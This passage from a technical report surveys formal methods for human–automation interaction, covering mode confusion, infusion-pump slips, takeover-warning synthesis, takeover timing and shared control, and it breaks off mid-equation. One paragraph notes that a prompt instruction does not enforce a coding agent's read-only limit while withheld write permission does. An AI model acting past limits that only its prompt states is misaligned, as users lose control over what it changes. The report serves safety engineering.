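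They also checked whether the user could get from any state to any other in a single step, which took over an hour on a laptop. The answer had to be no, because 11 actions can lead from any one state to at most 11 different states. The useful output was the list of pairs without a direct step.

A check on whether actions can be undone found a more worrying problem. Pressing "stop" puts the pump in the "on" state whether it is infusing or the infusion is suspended, and pressing "start" from "on" always makes it infuse. "Start" therefore undoes "stop" only if the pump was infusing before. A nurse who has learned that "start" undoes "stop" could restart the drug by accident after pressing "stop" during a suspended infusion.

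Visibility failures can be just as serious. Bolton and colleagues describe an infusion pump that should show one of three delivery messages on the top line of its screen whenever it is delivering medication, and only then. Model checking showed that a function key could replace the message during delivery. *Modelling and analysing the interactive behaviour of an infusion pump* (Campos and Harrison, 2011) argues that formal analysis gives buyers a systematic way to compare pumps, since manuals, demonstrations and trial use may not reveal such subtle differences.

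A usability expert still has to judge each violation, because a violation doesn't prove that anyone will be confused. The expert also has to understand the counterexample. When Campos and Harrison showed counterexamples to 16 computer science students, some mistook a table of states for a database table, and nobody using the table noticed that the run it described looped back on itself.

### Turning a procedure into a state machine

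A model can show whether an operator's actions can cause harm only if it includes those actions. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) includes them using the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), a language for writing task models like those in the previous section. When an activity has several parts, the task model also specifies how they fit together, for example that they must happen in order or that exactly one must happen.

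Every activity is ready, executing or done. It can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. For example, "change the displayed dose" can start only if the displayed dose is wrong, and it repeats until the dose is right. A translator turns the whole procedure into code for a model checker, which combines it with models of the device, its surroundings and the operator's goal.

One example is a car with simple cruise control approaching a traffic light. The requirement is that the car is never at the junction and still moving when the light is red. The model checker found this run:

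1. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on cruise control.
2. Another car merges, and the driver accelerates to get ahead of it.
3. The light turns red, and the driver takes their foot off the accelerator.
4. The car slows to the cruise speed, stays at that speed and runs the light.

The driver follows the modelled procedure throughout, but the procedure doesn't allow for cruise control still being on. This is a kind of mode confusion, and the search found it without any variable for the driver's beliefs.

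Real operators also depart from procedures. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass add errors automatically by letting the simulated operator disregard an activity's conditions. The operator can then skip an activity or stop it too early (an omission), do it again when it is complete (a repetition), or start it at the wrong time (a commission). These errors are slips, meaning failures of attention by someone who knows the procedure. A counter limits how many slips the operator can make, because an operator who could make unlimited slips would be close to the unrestricted adversary of the previous section.

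### An infusion pump that survives one slip but not two

Bolton and Bass tested this on a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medication within limits. A practitioner programs three values: the dose, the minimum delay between doses, and the most the pump may deliver in an hour. The specification is

□(delivering → all three values match the prescription).

They also checked that the formula was not true merely because the pump never delivers anything.

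With no slips, the specification held. With one slip allowed, the model checker found that the practitioner could forget to change the delay, press "enter" to accept the wrong value, and start treatment. The manufacturer could fix this by preventing the pump from starting until the practitioner has reviewed the prescription. A hospital that can't alter the pump could instead require the review in its procedure.

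| Design | Slips allowed | States visited | Time | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4,072,083 | 2 min 46 s | holds |
| Original | 1 | 1,591,373 | 1 min 10 s | fails |
| Pump enforces review | 1 | 43,033,617 | 23 min 41 s | holds |
| Procedure requires review | 1 | 44,532,648 | 30 min 14 s | holds |
| Pump enforces review | 2 | 98,736,453 | 32 min 19 s | fails |
| Procedure requires review | 2 | 3,655,441 | 1 min 48 s | fails |

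The first counterexamples with two slips included a slip that Bolton and Bass considered unrealistic, in which the practitioner mistakes the delay-setting screen for the one that starts treatment. They removed that slip and checked again, but both designs still failed. If the pump enforces the review, the practitioner can overlook the delay once while programming it and again while reviewing it. If only the procedure requires the review, the practitioner can overlook the delay and then press "start" instead of reviewing.

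A limit on the number of slips doesn't show how likely harm is. Suppose a practitioner overlooks the delay 1% of the time. If slips in setting and reviewing the delay are independent, an enforced review reduces wrong delays from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But a practitioner who doesn't know that the delay needs setting will overlook it both times, so the review won't help. This is a mistake rather than a slip, and the method doesn't generate mistakes. The method also leaves out operators who abandon a task and return to it later, which is common on a busy ward.

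In tests on very small models, the number of states grew linearly with the number of slips allowed, but it grew faster in the pump model. If growth were linear, allowing a second slip would at most double the 43 million states in the model of the pump that enforces review, to about 86 million. The search visited almost 99 million states before it stopped at a counterexample.

### What it took to make the pump small enough

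Getting such results can take a lot of computing time and memory. Bolton and Bass had earlier modelled a commercial pump, the Baxter Ipump, in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*. The pump has eight buttons, a key lock and a small screen. The model checker spent more than 24 hours translating the model into its internal form, then ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

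Some of the changes they made were harmless, such as replacing decimals with whole numbers ten times as large. Others removed parts of the pump:

- The model includes only a few prescriptions instead of every valid one.
- The user can no longer choose between millilitres, milligrams and micrograms.
- Clearing air from the tube and giving an initial dose are missing.
- There is no lock or security code.
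- The screen no longer goes blank after three seconds without input, and the alert that follows is gone.

The check then took about 5.9 hours, 5.4 of them for the translation. But errors seem likely to involve the missing features. Confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose a thousandfold, and a blank screen matters most to someone who has just been interrupted. The study with generated slips simplified further by treating each value as either correct or incorrect, so a delay of 9 minutes instead of 10 counts the same as a delay of 1 minute.

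### Applications since 2024

Writing the models takes expert time, which several recent projects try to reduce. In *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, Mercer, Pierson and Butler presented a tool for a home-monitoring service in which patients use a phone app, an AI system runs in the cloud, and clinicians work in a browser. The tool translates a workflow diagram into a model for the model checker SPIN, then marks any flaws on the original diagram, so medical staff can read and criticise the design without learning logic.

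Software can also derive a task model from recordings of people at work. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) tested this on 38 computer sessions. Errors in inferring the user's objectives affected only about 4% of the parts of the models, but they spread. When the software misjudged the scope of an activity, 83% of the smaller activities under it were also wrong. A model checker would still accept a procedure with these errors, so someone who knows the work should check at least the top levels first.

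*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) applies model checking to the cognitive simulations themselves. It translates a simulated person's reasoning into a state machine and checks whether the reasoning ever finishes and whether it reaches its goal. This can catch a simulated pilot who gets stuck because of a programming error before anyone uses that pilot in a proof.

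Other projects use similar models for testing. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) puts a language model in the role of the pilot who monitors the aircraft and operates its systems during an emergency, while another pilot flies. The simulated cockpit has readings the language model can query but not change, switches it can change, and hidden facts such as whether the engine is on fire. Rules determine what each action does, much as in Rushby's autopilot. But each test follows a single run, so the benchmark measures how often the language model succeeds and can't rule out failures in runs nobody tried.

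Mode confusion also occurs with AI coding agents. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that such an agent reads a request, chooses an operation and carries it out while the user sees a single turn in a chat window. It asks which part of the agent enforces each limit the user sees. If a user believes that an agent may only read files, the invariant to check is □(believes read-only → cannot write). Withholding permission to write guarantees this invariant, unlike an instruction in the agent's prompt.

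### Intent, motion and change

All these checks take the operator's goal as given. In the pump model, the prescription is always right, so no search can reveal that a doctor prescribed the wrong dose. In the autopilot model, a pilot who selects vertical speed just below 5,000 feet may want to climb further or just get there faster. The invariant doesn't include that goal, because it only compares the pilot's belief with the machine's state.

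These checks also mostly leave out continuous motion. In the repaired autopilot, capture stays armed when the pilot selects vertical speed near the limit, so the pilot's belief matches the autopilot's state. But if the pilot selects 4,000 feet per minute when the aircraft is 100 feet below the limit, the aircraft would reach the limit in 1.5 seconds at that rate. The model doesn't include altitude or speed, so it can't show whether the aircraft can level off in time. Bolton and colleagues report that Rushby and others later included continuous quantities in such a check and used it to find a known problem with speed protection on an older version of the Airbus A320.

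Learning is harder to include. Hajnorouzi and colleagues criticise earlier formal work for relying mostly on human models that are fixed or that describe what people should do. A method by Denis Javaux partly addresses this by starting with everything a pilot needs to know about an autopilot and letting the rarely used parts fade. The modelled pilot is then confused only in rare situations, which is plausible for someone with years of routine flying. But each check covers only one stage of forgetting, so a pilot who has just finished training needs a separate check.

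A software update can also change the automation while drivers keep their old beliefs about it. Rushby suggests checking a mental model of one aircraft, such as the A320, against a different aircraft, such as the A340, to find what pilots need to relearn. The same comparison would work for updates. Suppose cruise control used to switch off when the driver braked, and a new version resumes when the driver releases the brake. Checking the old beliefs against the new software would produce a run in which the driver brakes, releases the brake, and is surprised when the car accelerates.

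This doesn't work for automation that keeps learning, because there is no fixed version to check. The aircraft assistant in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* learns from a pilot's responses when to warn about an unreliable sensor. The formal model leaves out how the assistant learns and only limits the result. The assistant must not call a sensor unreliable when its error is normal, and must do so when the error reaches a safety threshold. Between these limits, it may learn whatever the pilot prefers. Guarantees that rely only on these limits hold as long as the assistant stays within them, but the pilot can still lose track of what it has learned. The display therefore has a bar that marks error levels red if they will trigger a warning and green if they won't.

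## Building a controller that knows when to call the operator

The checks in the previous section examine existing automation. Li and colleagues instead generate the automation from its specification, together with a monitor that calls the driver when trouble is possible. They start from a specification that no controller can meet, because whatever the controller does, other cars could move in a way that violates it. Other drivers rarely try to cause a violation, so the automation can handle most situations alone, provided that the monitor recognises the moves that lead to failure and calls the driver at least *T* steps ahead.

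### A restricted logic that makes synthesis affordable

The specification has to be in GR(1), the restricted part of LTL mentioned earlier. Its assumptions and guarantees can contain only three kinds of statement:

- what is true at the start,
- □*B*, where *B* describes the present step and the next one,
- □◇*B*, meaning that *B* happens again and again.

The restriction to GR(1) saves a lot of time, because synthesis from full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. If a formula with *n* symbols took 2^(2^*n*) operations, 5 symbols would need about 4 billion and 6 symbols about 18 billion billion. According to *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024), the time for GR(1) grows only with the cube of the number of states. Large models can still take a long time, because each new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states,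 which can make synthesis eight times slower.

GR(1) can't express "*p* until *q*", but some other requirements fit after a small change. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes how to rewrite requirements such as □(warning → ◇braking) using an extra variable *t*, which is true whenever no warning is waiting for a response. The requirement then becomes □◇*t*, because a warning that never got a response would keep *t* false forever.

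### Turning a winning strategy into a list of warning signs

If no controller can meet the specification, the environment (here, the other cars) has a winning strategy for the synthesis game, known as a counterstrategy. It specifies moves for the other cars that eventually break a guarantee, whatever the automation does. The algorithm of Li and colleagues turns this strategy into a list of warning signs:

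1. *Draw the counterstrategy as a graph.* Each node is a snapshot of all the variables, plus whatever the strategy has to remember. Each arrow is a move by the environment followed by a permitted reply from the automation.
2. *Mark the failure-prone nodes.* At some nodes, the environment's next move leaves the automation without any permitted reply. Others form loops in which the environment can trap the automation forever, so that something it must do again and again never happens. The algorithm shrinks each loop to a single node.
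3. *Find the nodes that are too close.* These are the nodes fewer than *T* steps from a failure-prone node. A call from any of them would come too late.
4. *Give each remaining arrow a weight.* An arrow into a failure-prone node has weight 1. Any other arrow has weight *pen* × *len* / *c*, where *len* is the number of steps from its starting node to the nearest failure, *c* is the number of moves the environment could make there, and *pen* is a penalty that the engineer chooses to keep the weight below 1.
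5. *Find the cheapest cut.* A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the start to a failure. Standard software finds the one with the lowest total weight.
6. *Turn the cut into conditions.* Each arrow in the cut becomes a condition of the form □(*a* → ¬○*b*), meaning that if the situation is *a*, the environment's next move isn't *b*.

The algorithm adds these conditions to the assumptions and synthesises an automation that meets the new specification. On the road, the monitor checks each move by the other cars against the conditions and calls the driver as soon as a condition fails.

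*len* raises the weight of early calls, made far from a failure. Such calls keep the driver busy for longer and are probably unnecessary, since the environment would need several hostile moves in a row to cause the failure. Dividing by *c* lowers the weight when the environment has many moves to choose from, because each one is then less likely.

### An example in which the driver is always called

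Li and colleagues illustrate the method with two variables. The environment controls *x* and the automation controls *y*. It helps to read *x* as "the road is clear" and *y* as "the car moves". The specification then has one assumption and two guarantees:

- The road is blocked again and again: □◇¬*x*.
- The car never moves while the road is blocked: □(¬*x* → ¬*y*).
- The car moves again and again: □◇*y*.

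No controller can meet this, because the environment can block the road forever. The graph has three starting nodes, one for each permitted combination (clear and moving, clear and still, blocked and still). An arrow leads from each of them to a loop in which the road stays blocked. All three arrows have weight 1, and the algorithm has to cut all three. This produces three conditions:

□((*x* ∧ *y*) → ¬○¬*x*), □((¬*x* ∧ ¬*y*) → ¬○¬*x*), □((*x* ∧ ¬*y*) → ¬○¬*x*).

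This means that in all three situations, the road must be clear at the next step. The car's own rules permit only these situations, so the road has to be clear at every step after the first. That contradicts the original assumption that the road is blocked again and again. The monitor will therefore call the driver at the first blockage after the start, even if it would have lasted only a moment. A car that never moves also meets the new specification, because no permitted run satisfies all the assumptions.

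Engineers could miss this contradiction if they searched only for a run that satisfies the assumptions. Such a run exists, but in it the car keeps moving while the road is blocked. The search also has to include the car's safety rules.

The much weaker assumption □◇*x*, meaning that the road becomes clear again and again, would have been enough. The car could then wait at each blockage and move afterwards. But a monitor can't use this assumption. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues explain in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) that nobody can observe such an assumption failing, because the awaited event may still happen later. Li and colleagues use one-step conditions because a monitor can check them immediately, but in this example those conditions make the controller always call the driver.

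### How a larger *T* moves the warning

A slightly larger graph shows the effect of *T*. Suppose a van is in the lane next to the car. It first either speeds up or slows down, then either settles back into traffic or drifts onto the lane marking. From the marking, it either returns to its lane or cuts in front of the car, which is the failure-prone state. The van always has two possible moves, so *c* = 2, and the engineer has set *pen* to 0.6.

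| Van's move | Steps to failure before the move | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 3 | 0.6 × 3/2 = 0.9 |
| Slows down | 3 | 0.6 × 3/2 = 0.9 |
| Drifts after speeding up | 2 | 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.6 |
| Drifts after slowing down | 2 | 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.6 |
| Cuts in | 1 | 1 |

With *T* = 1, the minimum cut is the single arrow "cuts in", which has weight 1, so the monitor calls the driver as the van cuts in. With *T* = 2, the state where the van is on the lane marking is too close to the failure, so the monitor has to call before the van gets there. The minimum cut is now the two "drifts" arrows, which have a total weight of 1.2, and the driver gets the call one step earlier.

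The earlier warning leads to more unnecessary calls. If the van chooses each of its moves with probability ½, the results are:

| *T* | Monitor calls the driver when the van | Cost of the cut | Runs with a call | Calls after which the van cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cuts in | 1 | 25% | all |
| 2 | drifts onto the marking | 1.2 | 50% | half |
| 3 | speeds up or slows down | 1.8 | 100% | a quarter |

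*T* = 4 is impossible because the starting state is only three steps from failure.

Going from *T* = 1 to *T* = 2 doubles the number of calls but raises the cost by only 20%, so the lowest-cost cut isn't necessarily the one with the fewest calls. Changing the penalty can also move the cut. If the engineer had set *pen* to 0.4, the two "drifts" arrows would have a combined cost of 0.8, less than the single arrow "cuts in", and the monitor would call the driver in half of all runs even with *T* = 1. Sadigh describes the same choice more generally, saying that a cut near the start is more cautious than one near the failure.

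### Following a car that another car can hide

Li and colleagues built the method into RATSY, an existing tool for GR(1) synthesis, and tested it on the road of numbered squares described earlier. One lane has even numbers and the other odd. Car A, the automated car, starts on square 4 and has to keep car B, which starts on square 6, in sight. Car C starts behind them in the other lane, on square 1. If C reaches square 5 while B is on 8, C can block A's view and path, and A loses sight of B one step later.

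With *T* = 1, the tool produced three conditions, all of which concern the first move. The monitor calls the driver if

- B moves to 8 and C to 5,
- B stays on 6 and C moves to 3, or
- B stays on 6 and C moves to 5.

If B and C only drive straight ahead, B can stay or advance one square, and C can stay or advance one or two squares. Three of the six possible combinations trigger a call. The driver of car A may therefore have to take over almost as soon as the automation starts driving.

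One step of warning is also very short. If a step lasts half a second, *T* = 1 gives the driver half a second to react, and the fastest reaction time that Li and colleagues cite is 1 second. *T* can't be larger from this starting position, because B and C can reach the dangerous squares in a single move. The example shows that the method produces conditions a car could check, but not that it gives drivers enough time.

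### What the theorem guarantees

For any GR(1) specification and any *T*, the theorem of Li and colleagues promises one of two results. If a controller can meet the specification, the algorithm produces it, and the car never needs to call the driver. Otherwise the algorithm produces an automation and a monitor that together meet the four criteria introduced earlier, with "minimally intervening" defined by the weights. This depends on several assumptions:

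- The driver has taken over by the end of the *T* steps.
- Every failure-prone state is at least *T* steps from the start.
- The counterstrategy is the fastest one. If the environment had a quicker route to failure that wasn't in the graph, the call could come too late.
- The environment picks each of its possible moves with equal probability.

The last assumption affects only the weights, so if it is wrong, the driver may get unnecessary calls, but they still arrive in time. If one of the other assumptions is wrong, the driver may not have enough time.

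The proof also relies on the automation driving properly between the call and the takeover. Bloem and colleagues point out that a controller synthesised from a specification of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" may do anything once an assumption fails. Their example is an air traffic system that works for up to 100 planes and could stop serving all of them when the 101st arrives. The monitor calls the driver exactly when an assumption fails, so engineers have to make sure that the automation keeps choosing permitted moves for the remaining *T* − 1 steps. Bloem and colleagues describe one remedy, a method by Ehlers and Topcu for controllers that still meet their guarantees after up to *k* violations of the assumptions, provided that they then get enough time to recover.

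In the model, the driver has the same information and the same possible moves as the automation, so if the other cars keep following the counterstrategy, no driver can prevent the failure either. Calling the driver helps if the other cars stop following the counterstrategy, which is likely, or if the driver has options that the model leaves out. A person can wave at the driver of car C, steer more finely than from square to square, or decide that losing sight of car B doesn't matter. The method is therefore more convincing for goals that a driver can give up than for avoiding collisions.

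### Choosing *T* from measured takeover times

The best evidence on how large *T* should be comes from studies of real takeovers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, though individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. With half-second steps, *T* would have to be 6 for the overall average and anywhere from 2 to 40 for the individual studies.

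The average takeover time isn't a safe choice for *T*, because some drivers take much longer than the rest. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that the average takeover time and its spread rise together. Engineers therefore need to add a larger margin to the average when drivers are slower on average, for example because they are holding a phone.

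Takeover time also depends on *T*. According to meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers take about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of warning. Suppose drivers who get 2 seconds of warning need 2.5 seconds to take over. If an engineer then sets *T* = 5, drivers get 2.5 seconds of warning but need about 2.6. With *T* = 6, they get 3 seconds and need about 2.75, so the warning is long enough.

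But Liang and colleagues found that takeovers get worse again when the warning is much longer than drivers need, and that drivers may treat very early requests as false alarms. In the van example, they would have good reason to, because with *T* = 3, three out of four calls turn out to be unnecessary.

Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. This could work with the algorithm, since Li and colleagues allow *T* to differ between drivers. Engineers could compute a set of conditions for each of several values of *T*, and the car could switch between them. During a drive, it could switch to a larger *T* only while at least that many steps from a failure.

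Some cars on the road give far less warning than any of these figures suggest. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two vehicles asked the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane (0.56 seconds on average for one and 0.47 for the other), which is roughly *T* = 1.

### The seconds after a takeover

The theorem guarantees nothing once the driver has control, and the most dangerous moment typically comes just after the takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than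 in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

These figures suggest that the automation should keep checking for collisions after the driver takes over. This would require a model of how the driver behaves during that time, and Li and colleagues left detailed driver models to future work. The figures don't show that taking over makes driving more dangerous. Drivers tend to intervene when a gap is already closing, and brakes need time to take effect, so the gap would probably have kept shrinking for a moment anyway.

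The order of events also differs from the model. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. Li and colleagues let the driver take control at any time, but *T* does not apply to a takeover that starts without a call.

### Handing control back

Li and colleagues only sketch how the automation could regain control. While the driver is in control, the monitor keeps watching the road. When the car reaches a state from which the automation can again meet its specification, given the added conditions, the monitor signals to the driver that the automation is ready. Sadigh's thesis, published three years later, repeats the sketch and still leaves the details to future work.

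One problem with this rule is that control could pass back and forth every few steps. In the van example with *T* = 3, the automation is ready to drive in the starting state, but the van's next move always triggers another call. This cycle could repeat if the van returns to where it started. Li and colleagues warn that frequent transfers would cancel out the benefit of the automation. One solution would be to hand back control only when the car is several steps further from failure than *T* requires.

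The driver also has to know that the transfer has happened. If the driver lets go because the automation is ready, but the automation is still waiting for the driver to press a button, nobody is controlling the car. Engineers could look for such runs with the mode-confusion checks from the previous section.

### Telling the operator what not to do

The automation can tell the operator which actions to avoid, rather than calling them to take over. In *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015), Tumova and Dimarogonas compute the least restrictive advice that allows the automation to keep the system safe. In their example, a person and a robot assemble products from the same parts and must never work on the same part at once. The robot can avoid any part the person is holding, but it can't stop the person from reaching for a part the robot is holding,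 so the advice is not to reach for those parts. A fixed division of the parts would also be safe, but it would restrict the person much more.

The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states. It adds every state from which every possible move leads into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. It then forbids every human action that leads into the set. If the starting state is in the set, no advice can keep the system safe. A state is ruled out only if every move from it is bad, whereas in the car-and-gap game at the start of this report, a single bad move by the driver was enough. The difference arises because the algorithm assumes that the person will follow the advice.

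Tumova and Dimarogonas measure how restrictive advice is by the average number of actions it forbids per human turn, in the worst case and over the long run. By this measure, an extra rule can give people more freedom. Suppose a worker can choose between two workbenches. At the first, the robot is so close that one action is forbidden on every turn, but at the second, none are. Advising the worker to avoid the first bench adds one rule at the beginning and removes the need for the later ones.

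This extra rule is soft advice because ignoring it isn't dangerous. If the worker chooses the first bench anyway, the system switches to the advice for that bench. Hard advice forbids actions after which nobody can prevent an unsafe state. If the worker ignores hard advice, the guarantee no longer holds and the system has to stop immediately.

Tumova and Dimarogonas didn't test the method on a real task, and it may not scale well. To find the least restrictive advice, the method compares every possible way of adding soft rules to the hard ones. With only 20 human actions that could be allowed or forbidden, it has up to 2^20, or about a million, versions to compare.

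### A robot that adapts before it asks

Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, handle larger problems and accept any LTL formula, not only GR(1) or safety. Their software computes a family of strategies for the robot. The robot switches between them to adapt to what the person is doing, and asks for cooperation only if that isn't enough. For requests that concern progress rather than safety, an adjustable threshold sets how often the person may get in the way before the robot asks.

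In one test, a robot arm and a person took turns placing blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. The model had about 7,000 states, and the software needed 6 seconds to compute the strategies. In another test, based on a cooking game, the computation took 3 minutes for a model with about 68,000 states, close to the 80,000 states of the car model with a detailed driver described earlier. Li and colleagues, by contrast, have to build the counterstrategy graph node by node, which both they and Sadigh name as a limitation.

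The cooking game also shows what adaptation can achieve. When the robot and the simulated human wanted the same soup, the robot never had to ask for anything. When they wanted incompatible soups, they ended up taking turns, and with a suitable threshold each got the soup it wanted about half the time.

The guarantee holds only if the person eventually does what the robot asks. A simulated cook who chooses actions at random will eventually make the helpful move by chance, so this test provides little evidence about what happens when a person understands the request and refuses.

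### Correcting only commands that fit no goal

The automation can also leave the operator in control and correct a command only when necessary. Gao, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications* (2020) with a small robotic car that a person parked remotely, using a steering wheel, pedals and a camera. The car park had a narrow bay and a wide one, and the automation didn't know which the driver wanted.

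Every 0.2 seconds, the software works out a set of commands for each of the two bays that keep that bay reachable without hitting an obstacle, even if the car drifts slightly. If the driver's command is in at least one of these sets, the car carries it out unchanged. Otherwise the software replaces it with a nearby command from one of the sets. To favour the bay the driver probably wants, it divides the size of each correction by the estimated probability that the driver wants that bay, and chooses the correction with the lowest score. Suppose the smallest correction is 0.1 for the narrow bay, which has a probability of 0.2, and 0.2 for the wide bay, which has a probability of 0.8. The scores are 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the software chooses the larger correction, towards the wide bay.

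In the reported drive, the driver was heading for the wide bay. The software corrected some commands, and the car hit nothing. After 4.6 seconds the car could no longer reach the narrow bay, which left the wide bay as the only possible goal.

Gao and colleagues prove that if both bays are reachable at the start, at least one of them always remains reachable, whatever the driver does. The question of how long a takeover takes doesn't arise, because the driver is in control from the beginning and the software corrects a bad command immediately. But the proof doesn't show that the car will ever be parked. If the driver stops in the middle of the car park, both bays remain reachable, so the software doesn't intervene and the car can stay there forever.

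## Probabilities and games between operator and automation

If a car can only sound a warning and the driver may ignore it, no controller can rule out a crash. But few drivers ignore every warning, so an engineer may be satisfied to know how likely a crash is and what it would take to make it less likely.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), let *p*(*s*) be the lowest crash probability the automation can achieve from state *s*. Then

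*p*(*s*) = min over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *p*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all states *s*′, and *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. For each action, the software averages the crash probabilities of the states that might come next, and it keeps the lowest average. A crash counts as 1 and safety as 0. The software repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

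Suppose the automation can warn the driver at a gap of 2 units and again at 1. After each warning, the driver brakes with probability 0.9, which ends the danger. Otherwise the gap shrinks by one unit, and the car crashes when the gap reaches 0. A warning at gap 1 leaves a crash probability of 0.1. Warning at gap 2 as well lowers this to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the best strategy is to warn both times.

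A game uses the driver's worst response instead of the average, so the driver ignores both warnings and the crash probability is 1. The figure of 0.01 therefore depends entirely on the human model. That model also assumes that the two responses are independent, but a driver who slept through the first warning will probably sleep through the second.

### A surveillance drone and a tired operator

Feng and colleagues used an MDP to plan missions for their surveillance drone. The drone flies itself between six waypoints while the operator steers its camera. Three of the waypoints are the checkpoints where the operator can choose the next road. The drone model has 63 states: the 6 waypoints, 8 angles of approach to each, and 9 points along the roads.

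The operator model covers workload, skill and fatigue. Workload is low or high with equal probability. In the baseline version, the operator gets a good picture with probability 0.9 when workload is low and 0.8 when it is high. After ten camera tasks, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by 0.7. If the picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. A rested operator therefore succeeds on 85% of attempts and needs about 1.2 attempts per waypoint, while a tired one succeeds on 59.5% and needs about 1.7.

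The combined model has to record the drone's position, the operator's condition and the number of tasks so far, so it has about 60,000 states. This is small for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker they used, which they say can handle up to 10 billion states.

One mission was to visit three of the waypoints quickly while avoiding danger zones, where an enemy might detect the drone. Flying between neighbouring points takes 60 time units and circling takes 10. The fastest strategy takes about 400 time units on average, with 0.75 expected visits to danger zones. Avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040. The best trade-offs between these extremes form a Pareto curve, where improving on one objective means doing worse on the other.

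These figures are averages. Tossing a coin before each mission to choose between the two extremes would give an average of 720 time units and 0.375 visits, although each mission would still follow one extreme or the other.

The best plan also depends on the operator. In another example, the drone had to visit the same waypoints using as little fuel as possible. The best route used 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoids danger zones and 5 with one who flies through them. The operator's choice of roads also shifted the Pareto curve more than skill or fatigue did.

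However, Feng and colleagues describe the parameters of their hypothetical operator as "fictional numbers", so the results show what the method can calculate, but not how a real crew would perform. Different numbers could change even the finding that roads matter more than fatigue.

### Why the operator becomes an opponent

It is hard to predict how often an operator will choose each road, and they may have good reasons to depart from past habits, such as a new target. Feng and colleagues therefore built a second model that assigns no probabilities to the road choices.

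This model can't be an MDP, because an MDP has only one decision-maker. If the engineers deleted the probabilities, the solver would choose the operator's roads as well as the drone's, which amounts to assuming that the operator always picks whatever suits the drone. A two-player game treats the operator as an opponent, so the drone's strategy has to work for any road the operator chooses.

But an opponent with complete freedom can keep the drone circling between the three checkpoints, as described earlier. The expected time to visit all six waypoints is then infinite whatever the automation does, so the solver can't use it to compare strategies.

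The delegation probability, the fixed chance that the operator leaves a choice of road to the automation, solves this problem. If it is 0.1, the operator makes 50 choices in a row with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. One delegated choice may not be enough, because the operator can send the drone back at the next checkpoint. But if the drone needs three delegated choices in a row, the chance that any given three are all delegated is 0.001, so this almost certainly happens eventually. The expected time is then finite, and the solver can compare strategies again.

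On the smaller mission with three waypoints, the worst-case expected time was about 3,500 time units even if the operator never delegated. An uncooperative operator can therefore delay that mission but not stop it. The mission became shorter as the operator delegated more often.

Engineers can estimate a delegation probability from training sessions, and it doesn't depend on a particular map. But the model uses the same probability at every checkpoint. An operator who delegates only unimportant choices might delegate 30% of the time overall but never at an important checkpoint.

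Feng and colleagues also describe a compromise between fixed probabilities and complete freedom, called an admissible operating region, which is a set of probability distributions that the operator's choices must stay within. Suppose only one of three roads from a checkpoint leads directly to the last waypoint. If records show that operators choose that road at least 20% of the time, then even in the worst case the drone passes the checkpoint five times on average before taking it. The solver can also identify which distribution in the set limits the mission most, so engineers know what to measure next. Focusing on that distribution seems a better use of scarce data than trying to estimate every probability equally well.

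### Blending two strategies to meet a probability bound

In the drone model, the operator and the automation make separate decisions. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, instead blend their commands at every step. Let *σ*ₕ(*s*, *α*) be the probability that the operator chooses action *α* in state *s*, and *σ*ₐ(*s*, *α*) the same for the automation. The blended strategy is

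*σ*(*s*, *α*) = *b*(*s*) · *σ*ₕ(*s*, *α*) + (1 − *b*(*s*)) · *σ*ₐ(*s*, *α*),

where *b*(*s*) is the operator's weight. The engineer gives the operator less weight in states where the operator is likely to crash. The software then looks for a *σ*ₐ that makes the blended strategy meet a probability bound while changing the operator's probabilities as little as possible. It measures the change by the largest difference in any state.

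The small example with two successive choices from the start of this report shows how this works. The system reaches the unwanted state only if both steps go wrong. A risky action goes wrong with probability 0.6 and a careful one with probability 0.4. The operator chooses at random both times, which gives 0.25, above the limit of 0.21. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that the blended strategy takes the risky action at the first and second choice. The requirement is

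(0.4 + 0.2*x*)(0.4 + 0.2*y*) ≤ 0.21.

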